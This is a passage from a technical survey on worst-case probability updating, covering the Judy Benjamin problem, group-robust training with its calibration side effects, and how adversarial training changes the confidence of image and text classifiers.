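Judy Benjamin is lost during a war game. The area has two Blue quadrants, held by her own side, and two Red ones, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Before her radio fails, her headquarters tells her that it does not know where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area rather than the Red Second Company area.

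Most people say that her probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 0.5, with 0.375 for the Red headquarters area and 0.125 for the other Red quadrant. The maximum entropy rule gives a different answer. In its general form, the rule picks the distribution that satisfies the new constraint and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one. Since Judy's old distribution is uniform, this is the distribution with the highest entropy among those in which one Red quadrant is three times as likely as the other. If s is the share of Red's probability that belongs to the Red headquarters area, and H(s) is the entropy of a two-way split in the proportions s and 1 − s, then

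$$P(\text{Blue}) = \frac{2}{2 + e^{H(s)}}$$

The term e^{H(s)} acts as an effective number of Red quadrants. It is 2 when they are equally likely, but only about 1.755 when s = 3/4, so Blue's probability rises from 0.5 to 2/3.755, or about 0.533. Odds of 9 to 1 would raise it to 0.591, and odds of 99 to 1 to 0.654. Any unequal odds favour Blue, whichever Red quadrant is more likely.

Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters was making Judy indulge in wishful thinking. Worst-case log loss better explains her shift toward Blue. If she kept Blue at 0.5, her expected loss would be 1.386 in Blue territory and 1.255 in Red, where the message helps her guess the quadrant. Moving some probability to Blue makes both losses 1.323. The shift lowers her worst-case expected loss, but the message contains no evidence that she is in Blue territory.

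The ambiguity set in this calculation includes every probability of Blue from 0 to 1, even though Judy had put it at 0.5 before the message arrived. If she also required that probability to stay at 0.5, the rule would give the popular answer. But the rule doesn't specify which of her old beliefs to hold fixed.

### A shift that Judy can foresee

If Judy knows in advance that headquarters will give her odds of either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3, she also knows that she will soon think Blue more likely than she does now. Before the message, she would accept $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if she is in Blue territory. Afterwards, she would buy it back for $53.27. She loses $3.27 wherever she is and whichever message she hears.

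This is a non-monotone credence of the drifting kind. The two-bit agent's individual distributions all updated normally, but Judy has only one distribution, and it drifts. Anyone who adopts the maximum entropy answer as their new credence distorts their belief as well as their report.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had raised a similar objection to Jaynes in 1971. They applied his rule to a physical system before and after someone learns the average value of a quantity, and found that the two sets of probabilities did not fit together. In Judy's case, the problem arises because an agent who conditions must expect her future credences to average out to her present one. Every possible ratio leaves her credence in Blue at 0.5 or raises it, so the average can be 0.5 only if she is already certain that the ratio will be 1 to 1 and therefore learns nothing from the message. Friedman (1973),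 in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, called the criticism "a difficulty verging on inconsistency" and defended it against two replies. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the interpretation of inductive probabilities*, rejected another defence of Jaynes's approach. In 1986 Teddy Seidenfeld strengthened the result by showing that, under very weak conditions, conditioning cannot reproduce the maximum entropy answers when the possible messages give different values for the same conditional probability, however much detail one adds about how the messages arise.

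The objection depends on what Judy expects to hear. The corresponding message about the two Blue quadrants would lower her probability of Blue to 0.467, so if headquarters were equally likely to send either message, the possible changes would cancel out. The guaranteed loss arises when she knows the message will be about Red.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a constraint is not an event that Judy can condition on. She can condition when she learns that she is not in a certain quadrant, but the message "the odds are 3 to 1" does not rule out any quadrant. Van Fraassen reads the message as an instruction to make her beliefs satisfy the constraint. On that reading she never conditions on anything, so the principle that her future credences must average to her present credence does not apply.

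This reply is right that none of Judy's four quadrants corresponds to the message. But hearing the message is itself an event, so she can assign it a probability beforehand and bet on what she will think afterwards. She still loses the $3.27, even if the message is called a constraint.

### Conditioning on what headquarters said

Grove and Halpern let Judy condition on the message by widening the space of possibilities to include what headquarters might believe. They assume that headquarters has some distribution over the four quadrants, that it always reports the odds within Red, and that Judy trusts it. They also assume that before the message she spreads her credence evenly over the distributions headquarters might have. Under this prior, the probability headquarters gives Blue is independent of the odds it gives within Red. The message reveals only those odds, so Judy's probability of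 Blue stays at 0.5 whatever they are.

Van Fraassen argued against that answer. If headquarters were certain that Judy was not in the Red Second Company area, he reasoned, its message would rule out one quadrant, and conditioning on that would raise the probability of Blue to 2/3. A rule that keeps Blue at 0.5 for all other odds would then have to jump from 0.5 to 2/3, while the maximum entropy answer approaches 2/3 smoothly. Grove and Halpern reply that learning that headquarters gives a quadrant almost no probability, given that she is in Red, is different from learning only that she is not in that quadrant.

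Their answer depends on their assumptions, as they acknowledge. Suppose instead that headquarters has a sensor in the Red Second Company area that would have detected Judy two times in three, and it has detected nothing. The odds within Red are again 3 to 1, but conditioning now raises the probability of Blue to 0.6. If instead a scout has reported signs of her that are three times as likely if she is in the Red headquarters area as in any other quadrant, the odds are the same but the probability of Blue falls to 1/3. She cannot foresee the direction of the change in either case. For example, the sensor might have detected her, which would have reduced the probability of Blue to zero, and the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.5.

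Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, show that the problem extends beyond Judy's message. They compare the maximum entropy rule with conditioning in a larger space that describes what the sender would have said in each situation. The two can agree when every message gives new probabilities for the same set of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as 0.7 for Red and 0.3 for Blue. But when messages give probabilities for overlapping events, they agree only in exceptional cases. The larger space is often hard to construct, and Grünwald and Halpern concede that Judy would almost certainly not have had one in mind before the radio call.

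## Group-robust classifiers: protecting the worst group at the cost of calibration

The forecasters in the previous section chose their probabilities directly. Classifier developers build a similar worst case into training, usually because a model that does well on average fails on some group of cases. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water may rely on the background and misclassify the few waterbirds on land.

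Group DRO trains the classifier for whichever group it handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted it to large neural networks. The developer divides the training data into groups, and the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups' distributions P_g:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[L(\theta, x, y)]\ =\ \min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

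The weights q_g are the groups' shares of the mixture and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the groups' losses cannot exceed the highest of them. Neither side depends on how common each group is in the training data or in the world.

The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from one of the groups and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's loss on the example. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a larger adjustment when the group's weight is higher. A group with a high loss therefore gains weight until the model improves on it.

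Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 63.7 percent under ordinary training to 91.4 percent, but lowered average accuracy from 97.0 to 93.5 percent. The method works only if something, such as ending training early, stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Otherwise every group's training loss is close to zero, and changing the groups' weights has little effect. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, networks trained to convergence with standard settings scored 41.1 percent in the worst group under both methods.

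Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that many researchers still consider group DRO the state of the art. They add that the method needs group labels, which developers often lack, and that having few examples from rare groups makes it hard to tune.

### When group DRO equals training on reweighted data

The worst case is a mixture of groups, so a developer might look for that mixture and train on it in the ordinary way. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, work out when this gives the same model as group DRO. They prove that at any local minimum of the group DRO objective, some weighted average of the group losses has zero slope. Otherwise, some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss, including the highest, so the point would not be a minimum.

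If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, a point with zero slope is a global minimum, so the group DRO solution also minimises the ordinary average loss on suitably reweighted data. For neural networks the loss is not convex, and the group DRO solution could even be a maximum of that average. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two groups and one parameter w, in which the losses are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny quadratic term. The higher of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, but their average has a local peak there, so ordinary training on an equal mixture of the groups would move away from the group DRO solution. They suspect that this seldom matters in very large networks, but say the evidence is not yet definitive.

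The right weights are also hard to guess. Sagawa and colleagues tried weighting every group equally. On Waterbirds, this came close to group DRO, with 88.0 percent accuracy in the worst group. On a language task, it scored 64.8 percent, lower than ordinary training (66.4 percent) and much lower than group DRO (77.7 percent).

### A disease that half the patients seem to have

Reweighting can change a model's implied belief about how common an outcome is. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 90 percent of sick patients and 90 percent of healthy ones. A model sees only the test result and reports the probability of disease. Of 10,000 patients, 90 of the 100 sick ones and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones test positive. The correct probability is therefore 90/1,080, or 0.083, after a positive test and 10/8,920, or 0.0011, after a negative one.

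Ordinary training with log loss produces these two figures. The average loss is 0.039, but the loss is 2.92 for sick patients and 0.01 for healthy ones. If the developer treats the sick and the healthy as two groups, group DRO gives more weight to the sick. When the sick get 20 percent of the weight, the best report after a positive test is 0.69, and the losses are 0.69 for the sick and 0.14 for the healthy. At 50 percent, both losses are 0.325, and no other weight makes them equal. The model then reports 0.90 after a positive test and 0.10 after a negative one, which would be correct if half of all patients were sick.

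The implied base rate depends on the test's error rates, not on the true base rate of 1 percent. Group DRO would lead to the same reports if the disease affected one patient in five or one in a million. But if the test were right for 99 percent of healthy patients and still right for 90 percent of sick ones, the implied base rate would be about 62 percent.

A simple correction restores the right figures. Let r be the reported probability, π the true base rate, π̃ the implied base rate and p the corrected probability:

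$$\frac{p}{1-p}\ =\ \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\tilde{\pi}/(1-\tilde{\pi})}$$

A report of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The true base rate has odds of 1 to 99 and the implied one has odds of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, or 0.083. The same calculation turns the report of 0.10 into 0.0011. In this example, group DRO has distorted the model's reports without destroying any information about what a test result means.

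The correction assumes that the proportions of sick and healthy patients differ but the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness* that such shifts commonly arise when developers deliberately sample some classes more or less often. If the test worked differently at another hospital, the corrected figure would be wrong there. The developer must also know the implied base rate. In a neural network this may be unclear, because the group weights keep changing during training and the finished network may not be optimal for any one set of weights. The developer may then have to estimate the correction from held-out patients.

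In Waterbirds, the groups depend on both the type of bird and the background, so reweighting also changes how strongly the background counts as evidence. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates these effects by writing the probability of a label as a product of three factors: one for the features that really indicate the label, one for incidental attributes such as the background, and one for the base rate. Among the training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds and 56 show waterbirds, so 1.6 percent are waterbirds. Weighting these two groups equally would raise the implied share to 50 percent.

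Here, though, the change is deliberate. Sagawa and colleagues treat the link between bird and background as an accident of the training data that may not hold elsewhere. Correcting the odds to match the training data would bring back the reliance on backgrounds that group DRO was meant to remove. The relevant base rates are those of the population where people will use the classifier.

### One forecast for several populations

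*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) proves a more general result about predictors that must serve several distributions at once. The optimal worst-case predictor reports the probabilities that are correct for Q*, the distribution in the ambiguity set with the highest generalised entropy. Generalised entropy is the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve on a distribution. For log loss, it is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the inputs are known. The result extends the maximum entropy result for forecasters to models that see inputs. In the disease example, Q* is the population in which half the patients are sick, because that is where the test leaves the most doubt.

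The theorem requires a proper scoring rule that is bounded, continuous and convex in the forecast. Log loss is unbounded, so it needs a cap. The ambiguity set must be convex and compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and the predictor must be free to report any probabilities for any input. A finite list of groups is not convex, so the set must also include their mixtures. Q* may then be a mixture that matches none of the actual groups.

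Verma and colleagues next ask how well calibrated this predictor is on another distribution Q in the set. They split its expected loss on Q into a penalty for miscalibration, called calibration error, and refinement error, which is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the forecast and how often the outcome follows it in Q. Writing H for generalised entropy, they show that

$$\text{calibration error on } Q\ \le\ H(Q^*) - H(Q)$$

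For the disease test, the model reports 0.90 after a positive result and 0.10 after a negative one in each of three populations. Its errors are as follows.

| Share of patients who are sick | Correct probability after a positive test | Refinement error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.286 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.179 | 0.146 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |

The two errors add up to 0.325 in every row because group DRO has made the loss the same for sick and healthy patients, and therefore for any mixture of them. The model is therefore worse calibrated in populations where the test leaves less doubt. Verma and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between calibration and refinement. The trade-off is exact for mixtures of the groups with nonzero weight in Q*, since these groups all have the same loss.

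In other cases the theorem gives only an upper limit on the calibration error, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no informative lower limit. A predictor can also be calibrated on a second distribution by coincidence. For example, one that reports 0.5 for everybody is calibrated in any population where half the people have the condition. Their paper is theoretical, so it does not establish how large these errors are in trained networks.

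The worst-case guarantee carries over only to decisions that weigh errors in a way consistent with the training loss. Suppose a hospital counts an unnecessary treatment as a loss of 1 and an untreated case as a loss of 4. It should then treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 0.2. If it relies on the reported probability of 0.90, it treats everyone who tests positive. Among 1,000 patients, it treats 99 healthy people and misses one sick person, for a total loss of 103. If it used the corrected probability of 0.083, it would treat nobody, and the ten untreated cases would give a total loss of 40.

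### When the true probabilities survive

Group DRO need not distort a model's probabilities. Suppose the groups differ in their mix of patients, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Reporting the true risk then minimises the expected log loss for each input, and so for every group. If the model can represent the true risk, reporting it also minimises the worst group's expected loss.

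The sick and healthy groups fail the first condition, because two patients with the same test result are in different groups if only one of them is sick. Grouping patients by their inputs is safer but can still fail. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for instance, groups patients by which tests they had. Doctors may order more tests for patients who show signs of illness that the record omits, so two patients with the same recorded results could have different risks.

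To see why the second condition matters, suppose that old patients have a 50 percent risk, young patients have a 1 percent risk, and the two groups are equally large. A model that is too simple to use age must report the same risk for everyone. Ordinary training leads it to report the average, 25.5 percent, while group DRO leads it to report 50 percent.

Even if both conditions hold, the true risks may be only one of many optimal predictions. The log loss for old patients is at least 0.693 whatever the model predicts, so no model can have a lower worst-group loss. A model that predicts 0.50 for the old and 0.40 for the young achieves this minimum, although it overstates the risk to the young by a factor of 40.

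Słowik and Bottou recommend an adjustment that removes this slack. Before comparing the groups, the developer subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss a model could achieve on that group alone. The difference is the group's regret, and training then minimizes the largest regret. (They call the subtracted amounts "calibration coefficients", although these have nothing to do with calibrated probabilities.) Reporting 0.40 for the young now counts as a large error. The adjustment doesn't help with the sick and the healthy, because a model for sick patients alone could always report 1 and have zero loss, which leaves nothing to subtract.

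Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, measured calibration directly on hospital records. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity rather than by outcome. In their largest dataset, which had 212,140 patients, the share who died in hospital ranged from 0.6 percent of those aged 30 to 44 to 4.1 percent of the oldest group. With few exceptions, the ordinary model's loss was higher in groups with higher death rates.

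When Pfohl and colleagues applied group DRO across the age groups, calibration error and loss increased, particularly for younger patients. Calibration improved slightly for the oldest patients in some models. We would expect this pattern if group DRO focused on the oldest patients because their deaths are harder to predict, but the study did not test that explanation. The least harmful version subtracted the entropy of each group's death rate from that group's loss, a rough form of the adjustment that Słowik and Bottou recommend. Across five prediction tasks, group DRO rarely did better than ordinary training on any measure.

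Newer studies have added little direct evidence about predicted probabilities because researchers mostly judge group-robust training by accuracy. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) finds that group DRO substantially improves results for minority groups, but the results it discusses are accuracies and the gaps between them.

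### Prediction sets and per-group thresholds

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, study a different kind of reliability. In conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of labels that should contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90 percent. The developer scores how poorly the true label of each held-out example fits the model's predictions, then sets a threshold that 90 percent of these scores do not exceed. For a new example, the set contains every label whose score is within the threshold. Octadion and colleagues call this choice of threshold "calibration" and state that they do not mean the calibration of probabilities.

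In the disease example, the ordinary model with a single threshold gives every patient a set containing only "healthy". These sets contain the right answer for 99 percent of all patients but for none of the sick ones. With separate thresholds for "sick" and "healthy", the set contains only "sick" after a positive test and only "healthy" after a negative one, so it is right for 90 percent of each group. The group DRO model gives the same sets when each group has its own threshold. But coverage within each group is not probability calibration, since 92 percent of the patients whose set contains only "sick" are healthy.

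Octadion and colleagues fitted the final layer of four pretrained image networks in five ways, including ordinary training and group DRO. They worked on the Waterbirds dataset and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading attribute. The target was 90 percent coverage. In one of the eight combinations of network and dataset, an ordinary model with a single threshold covered 89 percent of all test images but only 51 percent of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst group to 85 percent without changing the model.

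The thresholds mattered far more for worst-group coverage than the training method did. Coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with a single threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. Retraining a whole network gave the same pattern. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 52 to 74 percent, and worst-group coverage with a single threshold from 57 to 73 percent. With separate thresholds, coverage was between 86 and 87 percent with or without group DRO.

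Octadion and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result is true by construction. A threshold chosen to cover 90 percent of a group will cover about 90 percent of it whichever model produces the scores, although the lowest of four groups usually comes out a little below 90 percent by chance. Beyond this, the experiments show how far short the worst group's coverage can fall under a single threshold, and how much that shortfall depends on training. They also show that a developer can protect the worst group's coverage after ordinary training, without changing the model's probabilities.

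Separate thresholds often make the sets larger. For the ordinary model that covered only 51 percent of waterbirds on land, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Both tasks have only two labels, so the classifier returned both more often, which gives the user no information. Robust training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, but the evidence was too weak to rank the methods.

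Separate thresholds also require the developer to know each image's background, or each person's gender. When Octadion and colleagues predicted these attributes from the images instead, worst-group coverage stayed within two percentage points in 30 of 34 cases with their main scoring method. They advise against using such predictions to make decisions about individuals, since this would assign a person a sensitive label that they never disclosed and that may be wrong.

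## Adversarially trained image classifiers: confidence lowered, sometimes too far

Adversarial training protects each image against the worst small change an attacker could make to it, whereas group DRO protects the worst group of images. The network trains on the altered image that gives it the highest log loss within a small radius of the original. In many experiments, each pixel can change by at most 8/255 of its full range.

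Group DRO takes its maximum over whole groups, so it changes how much each group counts. Adversarial training changes only the pixels of each image, keeping its weight and label, because the maximum is inside the average. In the disease example, group DRO raised the model's probability of disease after a positive test from 0.083 to 0.90. Adversarial training would leave it at 0.083 if the attacker could not alter the test result. If the attacker could flip the result, the probability would be 0.01, the overall share of sick patients, whatever the test showed.

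### When an attack makes two inputs look alike

Suppose a classifier sees two kinds of blurry picture, A and B, equally often. Dogs make up 10 percent of the A pictures and 90 percent of the B pictures. An attacker who knows the correct label can leave a picture alone or change it to M, a picture halfway between A and B.

Let m be the probability of a dog that the classifier reports for M. The attacker can always choose M, so the expected loss is at least −0.1 log m − 0.9 log(1 − m) on A pictures and −0.9 log m − 0.1 log(1 − m) on B pictures. The average of the two is

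$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log m-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-m)$$

which is lowest at m = 1/2, where it equals 0.693. To achieve this, the classifier must also report 0.5 for A and B. If it reported anything else for A, say, the attacker could leave A alone whenever that hurt more than moving it to M.

Suppose a classifier reports the true probability of a dog for A and B, 0.1 and 0.9, and reports 0.5 for M. Its expected loss is 0.325 without an attacker and 0.854 with one. The attacker leaves the dogs in A where they are, for a loss of 2.30 each, and moves the other A pictures to M, for a loss of 0.69 each. In B, the attacker leaves the pictures that aren't dogs and moves the dogs to M, with the same losses.

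The classifier's outputs imply a belief that every picture arrives as M and that half of them show dogs. It would pass a calibration test on the original pictures, since half of those show dogs too, but it no longer distinguishes A from B. A developer could undo the distortion in the disease example by correcting the odds, but no adjustment to these outputs can recover 0.1 and 0.9. The shared value also depends on how common A and B are. If A were three times as common as B, the classifier would output 0.3 for every picture.

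Now suppose the attacker can make only smaller changes, so that no picture he can make from an A picture could also have come from a B picture. The expected loss is then lowest when the classifier outputs 0.1 for A pictures and all their altered versions, and 0.9 for B pictures and all of theirs. These probabilities are still correct, and the attacker can't change them.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, generalise this to any finite set of examples from two classes. They link two examples with different labels if an attacker could make them identical. A classifier's worst-case probabilities for the correct labels of two linked examples cannot add up to more than 1. Finding the best probabilities within these limits is a convex problem, which they solve exactly.

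### An attack that weakens the evidence

Real attacks rarely erase a distinction completely. Bhagoji and colleagues also solve a case with continuous measurements, and a one-dimensional version shows how a robust classifier can become underconfident. Suppose dogs and wolves are equally common, and a measurement x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for dogs and −1 for wolves. The correct log-odds of a dog are then 2x, so the probability of a dog at x = 1 is 0.88.

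An attacker who can shift x by up to 0.5 does best by shifting every dog down and every wolf up by the full amount. This moves the means from 1 and −1 to 0.5 and −0.5, and the best robust classifier then sets the log-odds of dog equal to x. At x = 1 it gives dog a probability of 0.73. That is correct for attacked measurements but too low for untouched ones, since 88 percent of untouched measurements at x = 1 come from dogs. The classifier still picks the more likely animal every time. If the attacker could shift x by 1, the means would coincide and the classifier would give both animals a probability of 0.5 for every measurement.

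Here, doubling the log-odds restores the correct probabilities for untouched measurements. Developers do something similar with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data.

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves that the pattern holds generally for two classes. A worst attack exists, and the best robust classifier under log loss outputs the class probabilities that result from that attack. The same attack is worst for every other loss the theorem covers. In the earlier example of the forecaster who knew only the average of a three-valued quantity, by contrast, the least favourable distribution changed when the Brier score replaced log loss.

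### Why trained networks lose confidence

In standard image datasets, pictures with different labels are too far apart for the usual attacks to make them identical. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in four datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the closest training images of different digits differ by 0.737 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.1. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094 after three duplicated or very noisy images are removed, and the usual attack limit is 0.031.

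So at these radii a sufficiently flexible classifier could fit every attacked training image with full confidence. But Bhagoji and colleagues found that the training loss of actual robust networks stayed above the theoretical minimum, and that the gap was larger for stronger attacks.

Lower accuracy on attacked images probably explains much of the lost confidence. One widely used robust network correctly classifies 90 percent of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but only 60 percent of attacked ones. Log loss therefore favors an average confidence of about 60 percent on attacked images. To the extent that the network cannot distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones, its confidence will also fall on ordinary images, even though it classifies most of them correctly.

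Some of this lost confidence had been unjustified. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) ranked test images by how small a change would alter an ordinary network's prediction and divided them into ten equal groups. On three datasets, the network's average confidence exceeded its accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally larger for images that were easier to attack. The main exception was the most easily attacked tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the network was fairly well calibrated.

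### Measurements of robust networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), the largest early comparison, compared each of 71 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with a network of the same architecture that had no adversarial training. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on ordinary images.

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a network's average confidence when it is wrong. A classifier that is 90 percent confident in every prediction and right 90 percent of the time is calibrated, yet it scores 90 percent on this measure. Any general drop in confidence improves the score, whether or not the drop is warranted. They conclude that robust models are not always better calibrated on ordinary images.

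It also reports expected calibration error, which is usually computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the reported error averaged 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 cannot have been computed in the usual way, because most of the ordinary networks were right about 95 percent of the time, and even total confidence would have exceeded their accuracy by only about 0.05. We can therefore learn little about calibration from this comparison.

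It is more informative to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For one architecture, a randomly chosen correct prediction on ordinary images had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93 percent of the time after ordinary training and 88 percent after adversarial training. Under a standard attack, the figure fell to 28 percent for the ordinary network, which means it was usually more confident in its mistakes. The adversarially trained network's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well, at 96 percent.

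*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 ImageNet models. In eleven pairs of models with closely matched architectures, adversarial training raised the average calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068 and lowered accuracy from 82 to 74 percent. The rise in calibration error is weak evidence because it passed only a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.2), and many of the models came from different teams using different training recipes. Across all 326 models, robustness and calibration error were not significantly correlated.

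To understand the conflict with the earlier study, Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison on three older ResNet-family networks. In these networks, robust training was associated with a fall in expected calibration error from 0.27 to 0.09. The smaller figures for the eleven pairs combine two error measures, so they are not on the same scale. The earlier finding therefore holds for the models it covered but not for a broader set.

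Both results make sense if adversarial training mostly lowers confidence, since that would improve calibration in an overconfident network and worsen it in one that was already calibrated. Suppose a network classifies 88 percent of a set of images correctly, but its confidence in each answer is 0.98. Halving its log-odds, as the attacker in the measurement example did, lowers its confidence to 0.88, which matches its accuracy. If its confidence had already been 0.88, the same change would have lowered it to 0.73. Hesse and colleagues' figures fit this account but cannot confirm it, because calibration error is the same whether a network is five points too cautious or five points too confident.

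In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) used a signed measure to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. They report that two adversarial training methods increased robustness but lowered confidence, and that one of them, which penalises confidence on attacked images, produced underconfidence under attack. They also devised an attack that lowers the probability of the correct label while keeping it the top prediction. In one example, an ordinary network's confidence that a photograph showed a Samoyed fell from 40.1 to 2.3 percent, but its prediction didn't change. Training on these images as well as ordinary attacks produced a network that resisted both kinds of attack and was about as robust as one trained with the standard adversarial method. This evidence is weak because the paper is an unfinished draft with two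 empty results tables, and its text contradicts its own formula about which sign means overconfidence.

### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

Distorted confidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 89 percent accuracy, which fell to 20 percent when an attack replaced words with synonyms. They then rescaled the model's raw scores so that its average confidence was 99.98 percent. Rescaling cannot change which label scores highest, so accuracy on the original reviews stayed at 89 percent, but accuracy under the same attack rose to 59 percent.

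The model had not become harder to fool. The attack tries changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence, so it gets almost no signal when confidence is always close to 100 percent. Pushing confidence down to almost exactly 50 percent had a smaller effect, raising accuracy under attack to 25 percent. Most of the apparent gain disappears once an attacker rescales the scores to a normal range before searching.

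Developers can produce this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues found that one adversarial training method made models almost 100 percent confident, and traced this to a step that normalises the gradients used in training. Adding the same step to ordinary training raised accuracy under the synonym attack to 53 percent. Developers who select models by measured robustness may therefore be selecting for miscalibration.

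Tests can overstate the robustness of image classifiers too. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that some models trained with TRADES, a popular adversarial training method, did far better against the attack used to monitor training than against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. Small batches and more classes made this gap more likely. The findings do not show whether miscalibrated confidence caused it.

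### Restoring the right confidence

Temperature scaling can correct confidence that is too high or too low by a similar factor everywhere. For ordinary networks, Qin and colleagues designed a more selective method based on label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's training target slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. They group images by how easy they are to attack, then adjust each group's target during training according to the gap between confidence and accuracy on held-out images, so the network learns to be less confident where it had been too confident. This improved calibration on three datasets, especially on images that differed from the training data.

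Another approach, which Grabinski and colleagues credit to David Stutz and co-authors, trains a network to be confident on ordinary images and to spread its probability evenly over the classes on attacked ones. The network then gives a clear warning on attacked images instead of classifying them, which suits a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Under AutoAttack, CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 64 percent to below 1 percent, and on many datasets its confidence rose as its accuracy fell. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images, penalizing differences between its outputs for an attacked image and for the original, in both the relative scores of the categories and the total strength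 of the evidence. The fine-tuned model classified 54 percent of ordinary images correctly, and 31 percent under AutoAttack. Under a stronger version of the attack, it had a lower calibration error than earlier robust versions of CLIP. That comparison used attacked images, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence on ordinary images was right.

Such measurements cover only the attacks that someone tried. *CalCErt* (2026) instead computes an upper limit on how badly calibrated a medical image classifier could become under any attack of a given size. It combines the calibration error observed in each confidence bin, a statistical allowance for limited data, and a bound on how much a small change to the image can move the classifier's confidence. The method works with many existing classifiers.

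### Losses that theorists call "calibrated"

Theorists also use "calibrated" for a property of training losses that has little to do with whether probabilities match frequencies. The number of errors under attack is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps, so developers minimise a smoother surrogate such as log loss. A surrogate is calibrated in this sense if, at each input, getting close enough to the lowest expected surrogate loss guarantees getting close to the lowest expected error. It is consistent if the same holds for the data as a whole.

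Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) prove in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that for linear classifiers no convex surrogate loss, including log loss, is calibrated for errors under attack. When two classes are about equally likely, a convex loss is lowest for scores near the boundary between them, where a small change flips the label. Some nonconvex losses are calibrated, and convex ones can be too if the class probabilities stay away from 1/2. The corrigendum also withdraws an earlier claim that calibration always implies consistency. That implication can fail when the developer restricts the kind of classifier.

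In the blurry-picture example, a classifier can have close to the minimum log loss under attack and still make more errors than one that always answers "dog". Suppose it reports 0.49 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.5 for M, and labels a picture "dog" when the report is 0.5 or above. Its log loss under attack is 0.695, and the minimum is 0.693. But the attacker can make it mislabel 55 percent of the pictures, while always answering "dog" mislabels only 50 percent. Moving the reports for A and B closer to 0.5 brings the log loss arbitrarily close to the minimum but leaves the error rate at 55 percent.

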